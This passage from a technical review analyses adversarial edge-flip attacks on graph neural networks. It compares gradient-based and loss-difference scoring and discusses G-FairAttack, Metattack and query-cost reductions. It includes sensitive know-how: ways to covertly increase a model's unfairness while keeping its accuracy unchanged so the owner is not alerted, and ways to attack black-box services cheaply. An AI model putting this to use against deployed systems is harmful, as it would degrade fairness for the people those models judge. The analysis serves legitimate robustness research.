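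Averaging slopes is faster than computing loss differences because one backward pass gives the slopes for many edges, so Liu and colleagues process candidates in batches. With 100 candidates in a batch and 10 points along each flip, they would need 10 backward passes, whereas loss differences would take 100 evaluations plus one for the unchanged graph. Batching introduces a small error when two edges in a batch share a node, because each then affects the other's slope.

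Liu and colleagues apply this method only to a shortlist of pairs, since applying it to every pair would take too long. They choose the shortlist by initial slope, and acknowledge that the original error remains at this stage. A flip like b in the example above, whose initial slope is zero, would probably not make the shortlist.

Wu and colleagues use integrated gradients, which also adds up slopes along a path but changes the whole matrix along the way. To score deletions, the path runs from a graph with no edges to the current one, and to score additions it starts from a graph with every possible edge. An edge's score is then its share of a joint change, which may differ from the effect of flipping that edge alone. Suppose the loss is the product ab, where a and b are the matrix entries for two edges, both present. Deleting either edge lowers the loss from 1 to 0, but along the path from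 (0,0) to (1,1), each edge gets a score of 0.5.

### A worked example on a graph

The rescaling in a GCN causes errors even without ReLU or squared terms. Suppose a node's margin is the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. The node's score is 0.5, and its neighbours a and b have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, so the margin is 3.0/3 = 1.0. Nodes c and d, which are not neighbours of this node, have scores of −0.4 and 0.2. The attacker wants to lower the margin with one flip.

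| Flip | New margin | True change | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a | 1.0/2 = 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Delete b | 2.5/2 = 1.25 | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Add c | 2.6/4 = 0.65 | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| Add d | 3.2/4 = 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.27 |

The best flip is to delete a, but the gradient chooses to add c. (The loss differences are the true changes with the sign reversed, because the attacker's loss is the negative of the margin.)

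The error arises because the average has a divisor that depends on the number of neighbours. Let n be the current divisor, here 3, m the margin and s the score of the node at the other end of the edge. The slope with respect to the edge is (s − m)/n, and the true changes are

adding the edge: (s − m)/(n + 1)

deleting the edge: −(s − m)/(n − 1)

The gradient uses the old divisor, 3, but the average is divided by 4 after an addition and by 2 after a deletion. As the attacker gradually adds c, the divisor grows and each further bit of the edge matters less. The margin's slope goes from −0.47 at the start to −0.26 at the end, averaging −0.35. As the attacker gradually deletes a, the divisor shrinks and the margin falls faster, at a rate of 0.33 at first and 0.75 at the end, averaging 0.50. If the divisor stayed fixed, the margin would change linearly and the gradient would be exact.

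In this simple model, the gradient always gets the sign right, and it ranks additions correctly against other additions and deletions against other deletions. It can misrank an addition against a deletion, because it estimates an addition's effect as (n + 1)/n times the true value and a deletion's as (n − 1)/n times the true value. This distortion is largest for nodes with few neighbours. With two neighbours, an addition looks three times as good relative to a deletion as it really is, while with 100 neighbours the distortion is only 2 per cent.

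Wu and colleagues observed that attacks on GNNs tend to add edges rather than remove them. The changing divisor may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because one of the attacks they examined, Nettack, doesn't rank edges by these gradients. Most graphs also have far more absent edges to add than present ones to delete.

In a real GCN, a flip changes the divisors at both ends of the edge, which also affects what the two nodes pass to their other neighbours. Zhang and colleagues derive exact formulas for this in their two-layer surrogate. The formula for each end of the edge contains the factor d/(d + 1) after an addition and d/(d − 1) after a deletion, where d is the node's degree before the flip. The attack can use these formulas to compute the effect of a whole flip without rerunning the full model.

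### The loss difference as an exact derivative

A loss difference can be off by up to β/2 as an estimate of the relaxed model's gradient. Under another way of extending the loss to edge values between 0 and 1, the loss difference is exactly the derivative, except that the sign is reversed for deletions.

Suppose each edge is present with a certain probability, independently of the others. Let F be the expected loss, meaning the average loss over all the graphs that could result, weighted by their probabilities. With two edges, present with probabilities a and b, this is

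F(a,b) = (1 − a)(1 − b) f(0,0) + a(1 − b) f(1,0) + (1 − a)b f(0,1) + ab f(1,1)

For M possible edges, F has one term for each of the 2^M graphs. Mathematicians call F the multilinear extension of f. When every probability is 0 or 1, only one graph is possible and F equals the loss on that graph. *Sum of Squares Submodularity*, a 2025 paper on functions of sets, defines F as the only polynomial that agrees with f on all such inputs and is linear in each variable, with no squares or higher powers.

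Because F is linear in each variable, its slope along one edge is the same all the way from 0 to 1, as *Sum of Squares Submodularity* also notes. The slope at the start is therefore the average slope over the whole flip. At an actual graph, this gives

∂F/∂A_uv = L(graph with the edge) − L(graph without the edge)

For an absent edge, the right-hand side is D(u,v). For a present edge, it is −D(u,v), and the factor (1 − 2A_uv) reverses the sign, as it did for the relaxed model. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026), a paper on computational complexity, writes the two states as −1 and +1 and gets half the difference, because those values are 2 apart.

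In the earlier example, f(0,0) and f(1,0) are both 0, and f(0,1) and f(1,1) are both 0.5. Substituting these values gives F(a,b) = b/2. Its gradient is (0, 0.5), so an attacker who follows it correctly chooses b. The formulas a − a² + b²/2 and b/2 give the same loss on every actual graph, but following their gradients at (0,0) leads the attacker to different edges. The gradient of a relaxed model therefore depends partly on the formula's values at fractional edges, which the attacker can never use in the final graph, while loss differences depend only on actual graphs.

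Xu and colleagues treat their flip variables as probabilities when they draw the final flips, but their gradient steps use the loss on a single graph with fractional edges rather than the expected loss F. In the graph example, giving c an edge of value 0.5 produces a margin of 2.8/3.5 = 0.80. If c is instead a full neighbour half the time, the margin is either 1.0 or 0.65, which average 0.825.

Computing F between the corners is usually impractical. On the 20-node graph, the exact value could require the loss on 2^190 graphs, or about 10^57. A result in *On the compounding of higher order monotonic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) implies that the derivative with respect to an edge at such a point is the average loss difference over random choices of the other edges. An attacker could estimate this average by sampling graphs. At an actual graph the other edges are fixed, so two loss values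 are enough to compute the derivative.

This also limits an argument by Akhondzadeh and colleagues that a black-box attack which approximates gradients through small perturbations can at best match PR-BCD, which has the exact gradients. The argument doesn't apply to loss differences from whole flips, because these don't approximate the gradient that PR-BCD uses. An attacker who can only query the model but sees all its scores can learn the true effect of any single flip, while the gradient gives a white-box attacker only a prediction of it.

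## Do loss differences pick better edges than gradients do?

Loss differences can't do worse than gradients at choosing a single flip for the model the attacker tests it on, because the attacker has measured the result of every candidate. But an attack makes many flips and usually targets a different model. The main evidence on whether the advantage still holds comes from G-FairAttack, an attack on fairness that Zhang and colleagues built on loss differences. It usually beat a simple gradient attack, but Metattack, a more elaborate gradient attack, did far better than G-FairAttack against ordinary GCNs. The attacks also differ in more than how they score flips, so these results don't isolate the effect of using loss differences.

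### What G-FairAttack tries to do

Some GNNs make predictions about people, and their owners may train them to treat groups alike. Zhang and colleagues measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' shares of positive predictions. If a model approves 60 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women, the gap is 5 percentage points. G-FairAttack tries to widen the gap without visibly changing how well the model performs, since a drop in accuracy could alert the owner:

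maximise U(A′), subject to at most B flips and |L_ord(A′) − L_ord(A)| ≤ ε

U is the gap on the test nodes. L_ord is the model's ordinary cross-entropy loss on the training nodes, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. In the experiments, ε was 5 per cent of L_ord on the clean graph.

The attack is gray-box, and the attacker also knows each node's group. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without ReLU. The attack is difficult because owners can make a model fairer in several ways. Some owners penalise the demographic parity gap. Others penalise the mutual information between scores and groups (how much a score reveals about a person's group) or the Wasserstein distance (how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's).

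To cover all three, Zhang and colleagues add the total variation between the groups' scores to the surrogate's training loss:

TV = ∫ |p_0(z) − p_1(z)| dz, with z running from 0 to 1

Here p_0 and p_1 are the distributions of the model's scores in the two groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two distributions added up over scores above one half, so it can't exceed the absolute difference added up over all scores. TV is also at least as large as the Wasserstein distance and, under an extra condition, the mutual information. A surrogate with a small TV is therefore fair by all these measures. But the attack needs a surrogate that responds to edge flips as the victim does, and a small TV doesn't guarantee that.

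### Two versions of the score

With D_f for a flip's loss difference in unfairness and D_o for its loss difference in the ordinary loss, the full score is

score = D_f − c · D_o, where c = Σ D_o D_f / Σ D_o²

and both sums run over all the candidates. If we plot D_f against D_o, c is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. The score is a flip's distance above that line, the part of its effect on unfairness that its effect on the ordinary loss doesn't predict.

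This is the version in the paper's pseudocode, which agrees with the method's derivation from the continuous case. The formula in the main text instead subtracts c times the absolute value of D_o, which changes the method. It also defines both lists used to calculate c as ordinary loss differences, which would make c always equal 1. This second difference looks like a misprint.

The choice of version can change which edge the attack flips. Take three invented candidates, for which c is 0.0015/0.0025 = 0.6:

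| Flip | D_f | D_o | Score in the pseudocode | Score with the absolute value | Score with the formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.030 | +0.040 | 0.006 | 0.006 | −0.010 |
| Q | +0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| R | −0.010 | −0.030 | 0.008 | −0.028 | −0.040 |

The three versions choose R, P and Q respectively. R makes the model fairer, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. It still scores highest in the first version because it reduces unfairness by only 0.010, while the line predicts a reduction of 0.018 for a flip with R's effect on the ordinary loss.

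R also changes the ordinary loss by 0.030, although the score should favour flips that leave it unchanged. The derivation keeps the ordinary loss steady, to a first approximation, if the attacker moves all the entries together in the calculated proportions. But the attack flips only one edge, and the derivation doesn't limit how much that flip changes the ordinary loss. Using the absolute value of this change would fix the problem when c is positive, as it is here, but would reward flips that disturb the ordinary loss when c is negative.

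A check before each flip enforces the limit by stopping the attack once the ordinary loss has moved by more than ε. In tests on a plain GCN and a fairness-aware one, the ordinary loss changed by less than 0.5 per cent. It changed much more when Zhang and colleagues removed both the limit and the adjustment to the score, but that test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Testing fewer flips, and testing them faster

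Computing the surrogate's output from scratch takes on the order of n² operations on a graph of n nodes. Choosing one flip requires testing about n² node pairs, so it takes on the order of n⁴ operations. On the smallest of the main datasets, a Facebook network of 1,045 people, that is about 1.2 trillion operations. G-FairAttack reduces this work in two ways.

It updates only what a flip changes. Without the ReLU step, the surrogate's output for a node is a weighted sum of features from up to two steps away, and the attacker can store the intermediate sums. Flipping the edge between u and v affects the outputs of u, v and their neighbours, and every other output stays as it was. (This depends on the surrogate's form of rescaling. In a standard GCN, nodes two steps away would change slightly too.)

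It also tests only a shortlist of pairs. The sign of a node's output decides its predicted class, so an output near zero is easy to push across. Zhang and colleagues rank each pair by

importance(u,v) = Σ (M − |output_i|)

where the sum runs over the nodes that the flip affects and M is the largest absolute output in the graph. Every term is zero or more, so the ranking favours pairs with many neighbours. Suppose M is 4. A pair that affects three nodes with outputs 0.1, −0.3 and 3.5 has an importance of 3.9 + 3.7 + 0.5 = 8.1. A pair that affects ten nodes, all with outputs of 3, has an importance of 10, although none of those ten predictions is close to changing. The ranking also ignores which group a node belongs to and which way the flip would push it. The best flip may therefore be missing from the shortlist.

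The stated cost per flip is on the order of

d̄n² + d_x · a · n

where d̄ is the average number of neighbours, d_x the number of features per node and a the number of pairs on the shortlist. The first term is for ranking all the pairs, and the second is for testing those on the shortlist. Which one dominates depends on a. For Facebook, Zhang and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the pairs, about 54,500, and each node has 574 features. The first term is then roughly 0.1 billion and the second about 33 billion. Such formulas leave out constant factors, but they suggest a saving of about 36 times over the 1.2 trillion, with nearly all the remaining time going into loss differences.

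Their timings are consistent with this. When shortlist size was varied, keeping 0.05 per cent of the pairs instead of 1 per cent cut both the number of pairs tested and the time per flip by 95 per cent. The attack's effect on the victim model was similar throughout that range, so a short list seems to lose little in practice, even though the ranking is crude.

The method also saves memory, because it never stores a gradient for every pair of nodes. Both of the main gradient baselines ran out of memory on the largest dataset, whose 30,000 nodes give a matrix of 900 million entries. Not all gradient methods have this problem, since PR-BCD avoids storing the full matrix.

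### A comparison on the surrogate

Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing flips by running G-FairAttack and two gradient attacks on the Facebook network. The gradient attack for evasion, Gradient Ascent, flips the edge with the largest predicted gain at each step. With a budget of 0.5 per cent of the edges, G-FairAttack quickly raised the surrogate's unfairness to its highest level, while Gradient Ascent didn't raise it reliably.

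For poisoning, the other attack was Metattack, which Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann published in 2019. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) describes it as alternating between training a surrogate on the current graph and flipping the edge with the largest meta-gradient. A meta-gradient is the derivative of the attacker's loss after training with respect to an edge in the training graph. Computing it requires differentiating through the training process, so it includes an estimate of how the trained weights would respond to the flip.

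At each step, Zhang and colleagues gave G-FairAttack and Metattack the same graph and the same trained surrogate, and recorded how much each attack's chosen flip changed the surrogate's unfairness. G-FairAttack's flips raised unfairness in 28 steps and lowered it in 1, while Metattack's raised it in 5 and lowered it in 5.

This result is weaker evidence for loss differences than it seems. Zhang and colleagues measured each flip's effect on unfairness with the surrogate's weights fixed, which is the same quantity G-FairAttack computes before choosing a flip. Metattack is designed to raise unfairness after retraining. A flip that does nothing at the current weights may do a lot once the model has trained on the altered graph, but it would score as useless in this comparison.

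The two attacks also optimise different measures of unfairness. The demographic parity gap depends on predicted classes, so it changes only when an edge flip changes a test node's predicted class. In the Facebook test set of about 313 people, one changed prediction would move the gap by about 0.6 percentage points if the two groups were equal in size. The gap's slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack can't use it. Both gradient baselines instead optimise a smoothed gap that replaces predicted classes with probabilities. Metattack may therefore have chosen flips that raised the smoothed gap without changing any prediction.

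Many steps in both attacks probably produced neither a rise nor a fall. If the budget was the same as in the evasion comparison, each attack could make about 267 flips, based on the dataset's edge count. The reported rises and falls account for only 29 of G-FairAttack's flips and 10 of Metattack's.

Loss differences have the advantage that an attacker can compute them for an objective with no useful gradient. But the comparison doesn't show how the two ways of scoring flips would perform on the same objective.

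Zhang and colleagues say their method "can provably increase the attacker's objective". This claim is subject to the usual limits of a greedy attack on a surrogate, and it holds only if the attacker chooses flips by the loss difference alone, not by the adjusted score. In the one step where unfairness fell, either no flip on the shortlist had a positive loss difference or the adjusted score ranked another flip above those that did.

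### Results on the victim models

The main experiments used three datasets. In the Facebook network, the model predicts a person's type of education, and the groups are defined by gender. In Pokec, a Slovak social network, it predicts field of work, and the groups are defined by region. In Credit, where edges link customers with similar spending and payments, it predicts defaults, and the groups are defined by age. The budget was 5 per cent of the edges on Facebook and Pokec and 1 per cent on Credit.

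The attacks targeted a plain GCN and three fairness-aware models. One is a GCN with a penalty on the demographic parity gap. FairGNN trains against a second network that is trained to predict a person's group. EDITS alters the graph and features before training to make the groups more alike. The comparison also included random flips and FA-GNN, an earlier attack that adds random edges between people who differ in both class and group. The table gives this gap in percentage points after an evasion attack, averaged over three runs.

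| Victim | No attack | Random flips | FA-GNN | Gradient Ascent | G-FairAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, plain GCN | 5.30 | 5.04 | 8.73 | 6.46 | 8.13 |
| Facebook, GCN with penalty | 3.06 | 0.22 | 4.67 | 3.99 | 6.84 |
| Facebook, FairGNN | 2.00 | 0.37 | 3.00 | 2.32 | 3.23 |
| Facebook, EDITS | 0.27 | 4.65 | 0.60 | 3.25 | 5.55 |
| Pokec, plain GCN | 7.13 | 7.11 | 1.57 | 3.59 | 5.08 |
| Pokec, GCN with penalty | 2.41 | 2.00 | 5.83 | 3.66 | 6.03 |
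| Pokec, FairGNN | 1.37 | 1.35 | 3.27 | 1.40 | 2.63 |
| Pokec, EDITS | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 4.25 |

G-FairAttack left a larger gap than Gradient Ascent in all eight rows. On Pokec, however, it reduced the plain GCN's gap from 7.13 to 5.08 points, making the model fairer, and the other attacks also failed there. FA-GNN, which computes neither gradients nor loss differences, beat G-FairAttack in two rows. Some of the increases in the gap are small compared with the variation between runs. FairGNN's gap on Facebook rose by 1.23 points, but the standard deviation was about 2 points with the attack and 1.8 without it.

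On Credit, where Gradient Ascent ran out of memory, G-FairAttack raised the gap from 0.63 to 3.01 points for the GCN with a penalty. It changed the gap by at most 0.34 points for the other three models, and against EDITS it had exactly the same effect as random flips. Accuracy stayed within about 1.1 points of its original value in all twelve cases, so the attack met its aim of preserving accuracy.

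The results for poisoning are more mixed:

| Victim | Facebook, no attack | Facebook, Metattack | Facebook, G-FairAttack | Pokec, no attack | Pokec, Metattack | Pokec, G-FairAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 6.33 | 33.33 | 14.99 | 8.39 | 44.90 | 6.15 |
| GCN with penalty | 4.63 | 9.45 | 15.65 | 1.55 | 4.88 | 7.76 |
| FairGNN | 2.71 | 3.86 | 10.64 | 0.80 | 6.08 | 3.91 |
| EDITS | 1.36 | 4.50 | 6.15 | 3.32 | 2.83 | 4.85 |

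G-FairAttack beat Metattack in five of the six comparisons on fairness-aware models, but Metattack did far better against the plain GCN. On Facebook, Metattack raised the gap by 27 points, compared with under 9 for G-FairAttack, even though Metattack's flips had looked poor on the surrogate at fixed weights. On Pokec, G-FairAttack again made the plain GCN fairer.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate. Theirs is trained to be fair, unlike the plain GCN victim, while the baselines' surrogate is itself a plain two-layer GCN trained on cross-entropy. They suggest giving the fairness term less weight when the victim is a plain model, but a gray-box attacker wouldn't know that the victim was plain. Tests on Facebook with other plain victims only partly fit this explanation. Against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, Metattack raised the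 gap to 74.62 points and G-FairAttack to 9.85. Against GraphSAGE, another common design, the gaps were nearly equal, at 19.16 and 18.89.

Metattack may also have gained from its estimate of how training responds to a flip, which G-FairAttack's loss differences leave out.

### Separating the score from the surrogate

Besides using loss differences, G-FairAttack differs from Gradient Ascent in at least four other ways. Its surrogate has no ReLU step, it trains that surrogate with the extra fairness term, it optimises the actual gap rather than a smoothed one, and it adjusts its scores for the ordinary loss. Any of these could explain its lead in the evasion experiments.

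Another experiment removes the fairness term from G-FairAttack's surrogate but keeps the loss differences. In evasion attacks on Facebook, the full version raised FairGNN's gap from 6.23 to 8.62 points, while the version without the term raised it only to 6.35. Against EDITS, both versions raised the gap from 1.15 to 4.19 points. Training the surrogate with the fairness term thus accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect on FairGNN and none of its effect on EDITS.

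We can compare the version without a fairness term to Gradient Ascent, whose surrogate also had none. Loss differences gained 0.12 points against FairGNN and 3.04 against EDITS, while Gradient Ascent gained 0.32 and 2.98. On these numbers, loss differences have no clear advantage here. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from two experiments in which the victims had different gaps before the attack, but it is closer to a test of the scoring method than the main results are.

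A comparison with PR-BCD, again adapted to use a smoothed gap, leaves the same doubt. On the Facebook data, G-FairAttack produced a larger gap than PR-BCD for three of the four models built on GraphSAGE and the same gap for the fourth. For the plain model, PR-BCD reduced the gap from 16.71 to 15.23 points, while G-FairAttack raised it to 18.71. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to their surrogate loss and their constraint on the ordinary loss, not to the loss differences.

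A cleaner test would use one surrogate, one smooth objective and one list of candidates, and change only the scoring rule. Loss differences would by construction pick the best candidate at any single step on the surrogate, so the test would need to measure how large the advantage is, whether it lasts over many flips, and how much carries over to the victim.

### After 2023

More recent work has added evidence that gradients can be wrong, but not that using them makes attacks much weaker. The wrong signs that Akhondzadeh and colleagues found on CoraML appeared with both a margin-based loss and cross-entropy, so they aren't specific to one loss.

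Gradient scores are still used. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper on attacks that distort a GNN's confidence, describes the Fast Gradient Attack, which chooses flips by the gradient's prediction. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses the same approximation to explain a model's predictions by looking for a few edge changes that would alter them. The approximation can be adequate for finding promising edges even when the predicted size of the effect is wrong, as long as the method checks the final graph.

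Gradient methods can also improve without switching to loss differences. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* found that Metattack spreads its flips unevenly between labelled and unlabelled nodes, and changed the surrogate's training objective to address this. For fairness, *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (Kang et al., 2024) reports that its meta-learning attack, FATE, increased the bias of both ordinary and fairness-aware GNNs while maintaining their performance. An attacker can therefore pursue G-FairAttack's aim without scoring flips by loss differences.

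Either scoring method is useful only if the attacker can flip the edges it selects. In *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that all earlier fairness attacks on graphs need to alter links between existing nodes, which a real system may prohibit. Their attack adds new nodes instead.

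## How many queries does it take, and how can the number be cut?

A greedy attack that measures every candidate flip can easily need millions of queries. With M candidate pairs, the first round takes one query for the unchanged graph and one for each pair. Each later round has one candidate fewer, and the attacker already knows the loss on the current graph. The number of queries for B flips is therefore

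1 + M + (M − 1) + … + (M − B + 1) = 1 + BM − B(B − 1)/2

The Facebook network that Zhang and colleagues attacked has 1,045 nodes and 545,490 pairs of nodes, so 100 flips take 54,544,051 queries. At $2.40 per thousand, the price quoted earlier for a commercial image classifier, these queries would cost about $131,000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the same 100 flips on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, would take over 19 billion queries.

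An attacker who tests flips on a surrogate makes no queries to the target but has to run the surrogate as many times as they would have queried the target. Gradient attacks avoid these repeated runs but still require some computation for every pair of nodes. Dai and colleagues put the computation for their own gradient attack at no less than the square of the number of nodes, and concluded that it couldn't scale to large graphs without further approximation.

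Poisoning takes more computation, because an exact loss difference requires training a new model for every candidate flip, or 54.5 million models in this example. If each took one second to train, the attack would last 631 days. Training also usually starts from random weights, so two models trained on the same graph can have different losses, and the attacker may need several models per candidate to separate a flip's effect from chance. Zhang and colleagues retrain only after each chosen flip, so 100 flips take about 100 retrainings. Their running-time formula excludes this retraining because they can't control how long it takes to converge.

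### Noise and rounding

These counts assume that every query returns the exact loss. Some models give a slightly different score each time, for example because they sample neighbours at random or because the owner adds noise as a defence. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in the loss. If the attacker measures the loss r times before a flip and r times after it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/r). For a true difference D to be two standard errors from zero, the attacker needs

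r = 8s²/D²

With s = 0.01 and D = 0.005, the attacker needs 32 repeats of each measurement, or 64 queries for one flip. A flip with half the effect needs four times as many. The attacker can save some queries because all candidate flips share the measurement of the unchanged graph. If they repeat that measurement often enough to make its error negligible, each candidate needs only 4s²/D² repeats, which is 16 here.

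If none of the 545,490 flips had any effect, about 12,400 would still seem to raise the loss by more than two standard errors, so that is a low threshold for this many candidates. A sensible attacker would therefore test every flip a few times, then use the remaining queries on the most promising ones.

Repeating a query doesn't reduce rounding error, because the same score always rounds the same way. If a service returns scores to three decimals, each score can be off by up to 0.0005, a margin between two scores by up to 0.001, and the difference between two margins by up to 0.002. Flips whose effects differ by less than 0.002 may therefore be ranked in the wrong order.

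Noise and rounding cause much more trouble for ZOO because it divides the difference between two losses by 2h = 0.0002, which multiplies any error by 5,000. If the loss is linear with a slope of 0.005, ZOO's two loss values differ by only 0.000001. With the same noise as before, the attacker would need 800 million repeats of each measurement instead of 32, and rounding to three decimals would usually hide the difference. A flip moves the entry by a whole unit, so the same slope produces a difference of 0.005, and the attacker doesn't have to divide by a small number. Larger steps would reduce the problem for ZOO but make its slope estimates less accurate, a trade-off the graph attacker doesn't face.

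### Testing fewer candidates

The safest saving is to skip flips that can't affect the target. In a standard GCN with two layers, a flip can change a node's output only if at least one end of the edge is within two steps of that node. If R nodes are that close, counting the target itself, the number of pairs with at least one end among them is

R(2N − R − 1)/2

For N = 1,045 and R = 30, this leaves 30,885 candidate pairs, about one eighteenth of the total. The reduction is smaller on dense graphs. People in the Facebook network have about 100 friends on average, so even the target and their direct friends account for about 102,000 candidate pairs, and friends of friends may include most of the network.

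This restriction excludes no useful flips if the attacker knows how many layers the model has. An attacker who doesn't know can flip a batch of edges further away and check whether the target's output changes. However, some models combine information from the whole graph in one step, so any flip can affect the target's output. The restriction also fails for poisoning, since an edge anywhere in the training graph can influence the learned weights.

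Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a stricter rule in EvA, an attack that searches over sets of flips. When EvA changes a set at random, each new edge must have at least one end among the attacked nodes that the model still classifies correctly. On CoraML, with a budget of 10 per cent of the edges, the model's accuracy after the attack was 42.0 per cent with this rule and 48.3 per cent without it. With a budget of 1 per cent, the rule made almost no difference. It can miss useful flips between two of a target's neighbours.

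Testing a random subset of pairs saves far more queries. Testing 300 random pairs for each of 100 flips takes 30,001 queries instead of 54.5 million, and each sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the best 1 per cent of pairs. This works well if thousands of flips are nearly as good as the best. If only ten flips in the whole graph matter, a sample of 300 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including any of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest random sampling as a faster alternative to their shortlist, but warn that errors may increase unless the attacker chooses the sampling distribution carefully.

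The attacker can also reuse scores from one step to the next. Scoring all pairs once and making the best 100 flips takes 545,491 queries, a hundredth of the number needed to rescore all pairs before each flip. The risk is that each flip changes the effects of others. In the earlier example of a node whose margin is an average, deleting neighbour b at first raises the margin by 0.25, but it has no effect once neighbour a has been deleted.

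Some scores stay the same after a flip, though. If the attacker's loss is a sum over target nodes and no target responds to both of two flips, making one flip can't change the loss difference of the other. On a sparse graph, the attacker can therefore retest only the candidates near the last flip and keep the remaining scores without any error. The attacker can't assume that effects only shrink as flips accumulate, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues give examples of flips that reverse each other's effects. If that assumption held, an old score would be an upper limit, and the attacker could stop retesting once a fresh score beat all the old ones.

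### Testing separate parts of the graph together

When one query returns scores for every node, the attacker can test flips in different parts of the graph at the same time. Suppose flip P can affect only nodes 1 to 50 and flip Q only nodes 51 to 100. After making both flips, the attacker adds up the changes in loss over nodes 1 to 50 to get P's exact loss difference, and over nodes 51 to 100 to get Q's.

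On a graph the size of Cora (2,708 nodes), at most 54 flips could share a query if each affects 50 nodes. The real number would be lower because neighbourhoods overlap, and on a dense network even two flips may not be able to share one. The method also works only if the attack targets many nodes. With a single target, every useful flip changes the same output, so the attacker can't tell which flip caused the change.

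Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a different kind of grouping that also works for a single target. They combine several altered copies of the graph into one larger graph, with no edges between the copies, and run the model on it once. EvA can usually evaluate a whole generation of candidate attacks this way. This saves time on the attacker's own machine, but the model still processes every copy. A company that charges by input size would charge for all of them, and someone attacking a live social network can't submit copies of it.

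They also divide the target nodes into groups and attack one group after another, giving each a share of the budget. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a large citation network, this lowered accuracy from 65.2 to 51.6 per cent with a 5 per cent budget, but it didn't help on the smaller CoraML. A greedy attack would save queries by testing only the candidates near the current group. The attacker has to decide in advance how much of the budget each group gets, and later flips may undo earlier successes.

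### Predicting effects from earlier measurements

Another way to save queries is to measure the effects of some flips and predict the rest. Recent work on graph-based retrieval takes this approach. A retrieval system of this kind ranks the nodes of a graph, such as papers or products, by how well they match a search. The attacker wants to push one node down the ranking. Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, in *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, a paper submitted to a 2026 conference, do this by deleting edges at the target:

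1. For each training target, compute its average match score with all its edges, and again with each edge removed. This takes d + 1 evaluations for a target with d edges.
2. Record how much each deletion lowers the score, counting any increase as zero. Apart from that adjustment, these are loss differences for deletions.
3. Train a model to predict the recorded values from features of each edge and its surroundings, using several random samples of the neighbourhood.
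4. To attack a target, average the predictions over several such samples and delete the B edges with the highest averages. This step needs no further evaluations.

With one of the two retrieval models tested, five deletions pushed targets on PubMed down by 76.8 places on average, compared with 27.6 for the best competing method, a rule based on the neighbours' degrees. On CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, the figures were 17.0 and 10.9. NAG-R, a competing black-box method that works with the full adjacency matrix, exceeded the four-day time limit on CoraFull.

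These results don't show how many evaluations the predictor saves, because Hosseini and colleagues didn't compare it with an attack that measures each deletion at the target. That attack may take few evaluations. A PubMed node has four or five edges on average, so measuring all of its deletions once takes five or six evaluations. Their targets probably had more edges, since otherwise five deletions chosen by any method would have removed nearly all of them. The predictor can save evaluations only on new targets, because the attacker has already measured every deletion for the targets used in training. It would be more useful for additions, where a target has thousands of candidates, but the attack only deletes edges.

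A related manuscript, *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, trains its predictor to rank deletions rather than estimate the size of their effects. On three citation networks and two types of GNN, the method demoted 53 to 85 per cent of targets, compared with 36 to 73 per cent for the better of two simple rules. The manuscript claims that the method is much more efficient than exhaustive search, but its comparison is between testing every edge in the graph and scoring only the edges at the target, and it leaves out the measurements needed for training.

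Predictors at least let an attacker use the same measurements for many targets. QUGIA, an attack that adds new nodes and uses queries instead of a surrogate, has to repeat its sampling for each target graph, according to *PEANUT* (2026). The query-free attack by Gao and colleagues uses only the attacked nodes' immediate surroundings, labels and features, and each change replaces one edge with another of the same type. Without queries, the attacker can't check whether a flip works on the real model before making it.

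### Flipping random groups

ZO-GTA, an early attack, tests many flips together without separating their effects. In *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted a fast attack so they could train models on attacked graphs and so make the models more robust. They used loss values in case the gradient was unavailable, and to save memory on very large graphs. ZO-GTA flips n random entries and computes the loss. If the loss has risen, it keeps all n flips, and otherwise it undoes them all. It repeats this until it has used the budget.

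The printed algorithm seems to contain a mistake. It compares each new loss with the loss from the previous attempt, even if it rejected that attempt. Suppose the current graph has a loss of 1.00. The first group of flips lowers the loss to 0.90, so the algorithm undoes them. The second group gives 0.95, and the algorithm keeps it because 0.95 is higher than 0.90, even though the loss has fallen from 1.00. The algorithm should compare each new loss with the loss on the graph it has kept. The paper's text describes keeping only flips that help to raise the loss, so the code used in the experiments may have been correct.

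The table shows the percentage of test nodes that a GCN misclassified after each attack. DICE is a simple rule that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. GTA flips the n edges with the largest predicted gains each time it computes the gradient. The last column gives the better of two relaxed attacks from 2019.

| Dataset | No attack | DICE | ZO-GTA | GTA | Relaxed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
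| Cora | 18.2 | 18.9 | 24.9 | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| Citeseer | 28.9 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| PubMed | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 19.3 | not feasible |

ZO-GTA came close to GTA and was faster on Citeseer (21 seconds versus 36). The paper reports running times but not how many random groups ZO-GTA tried, so we can't tell how many queries a black-box attacker would need. Both attacks became weaker as n increased. For GTA, a larger n means more flips from the same gradient, so this is evidence that reusing scores weakens the attack.

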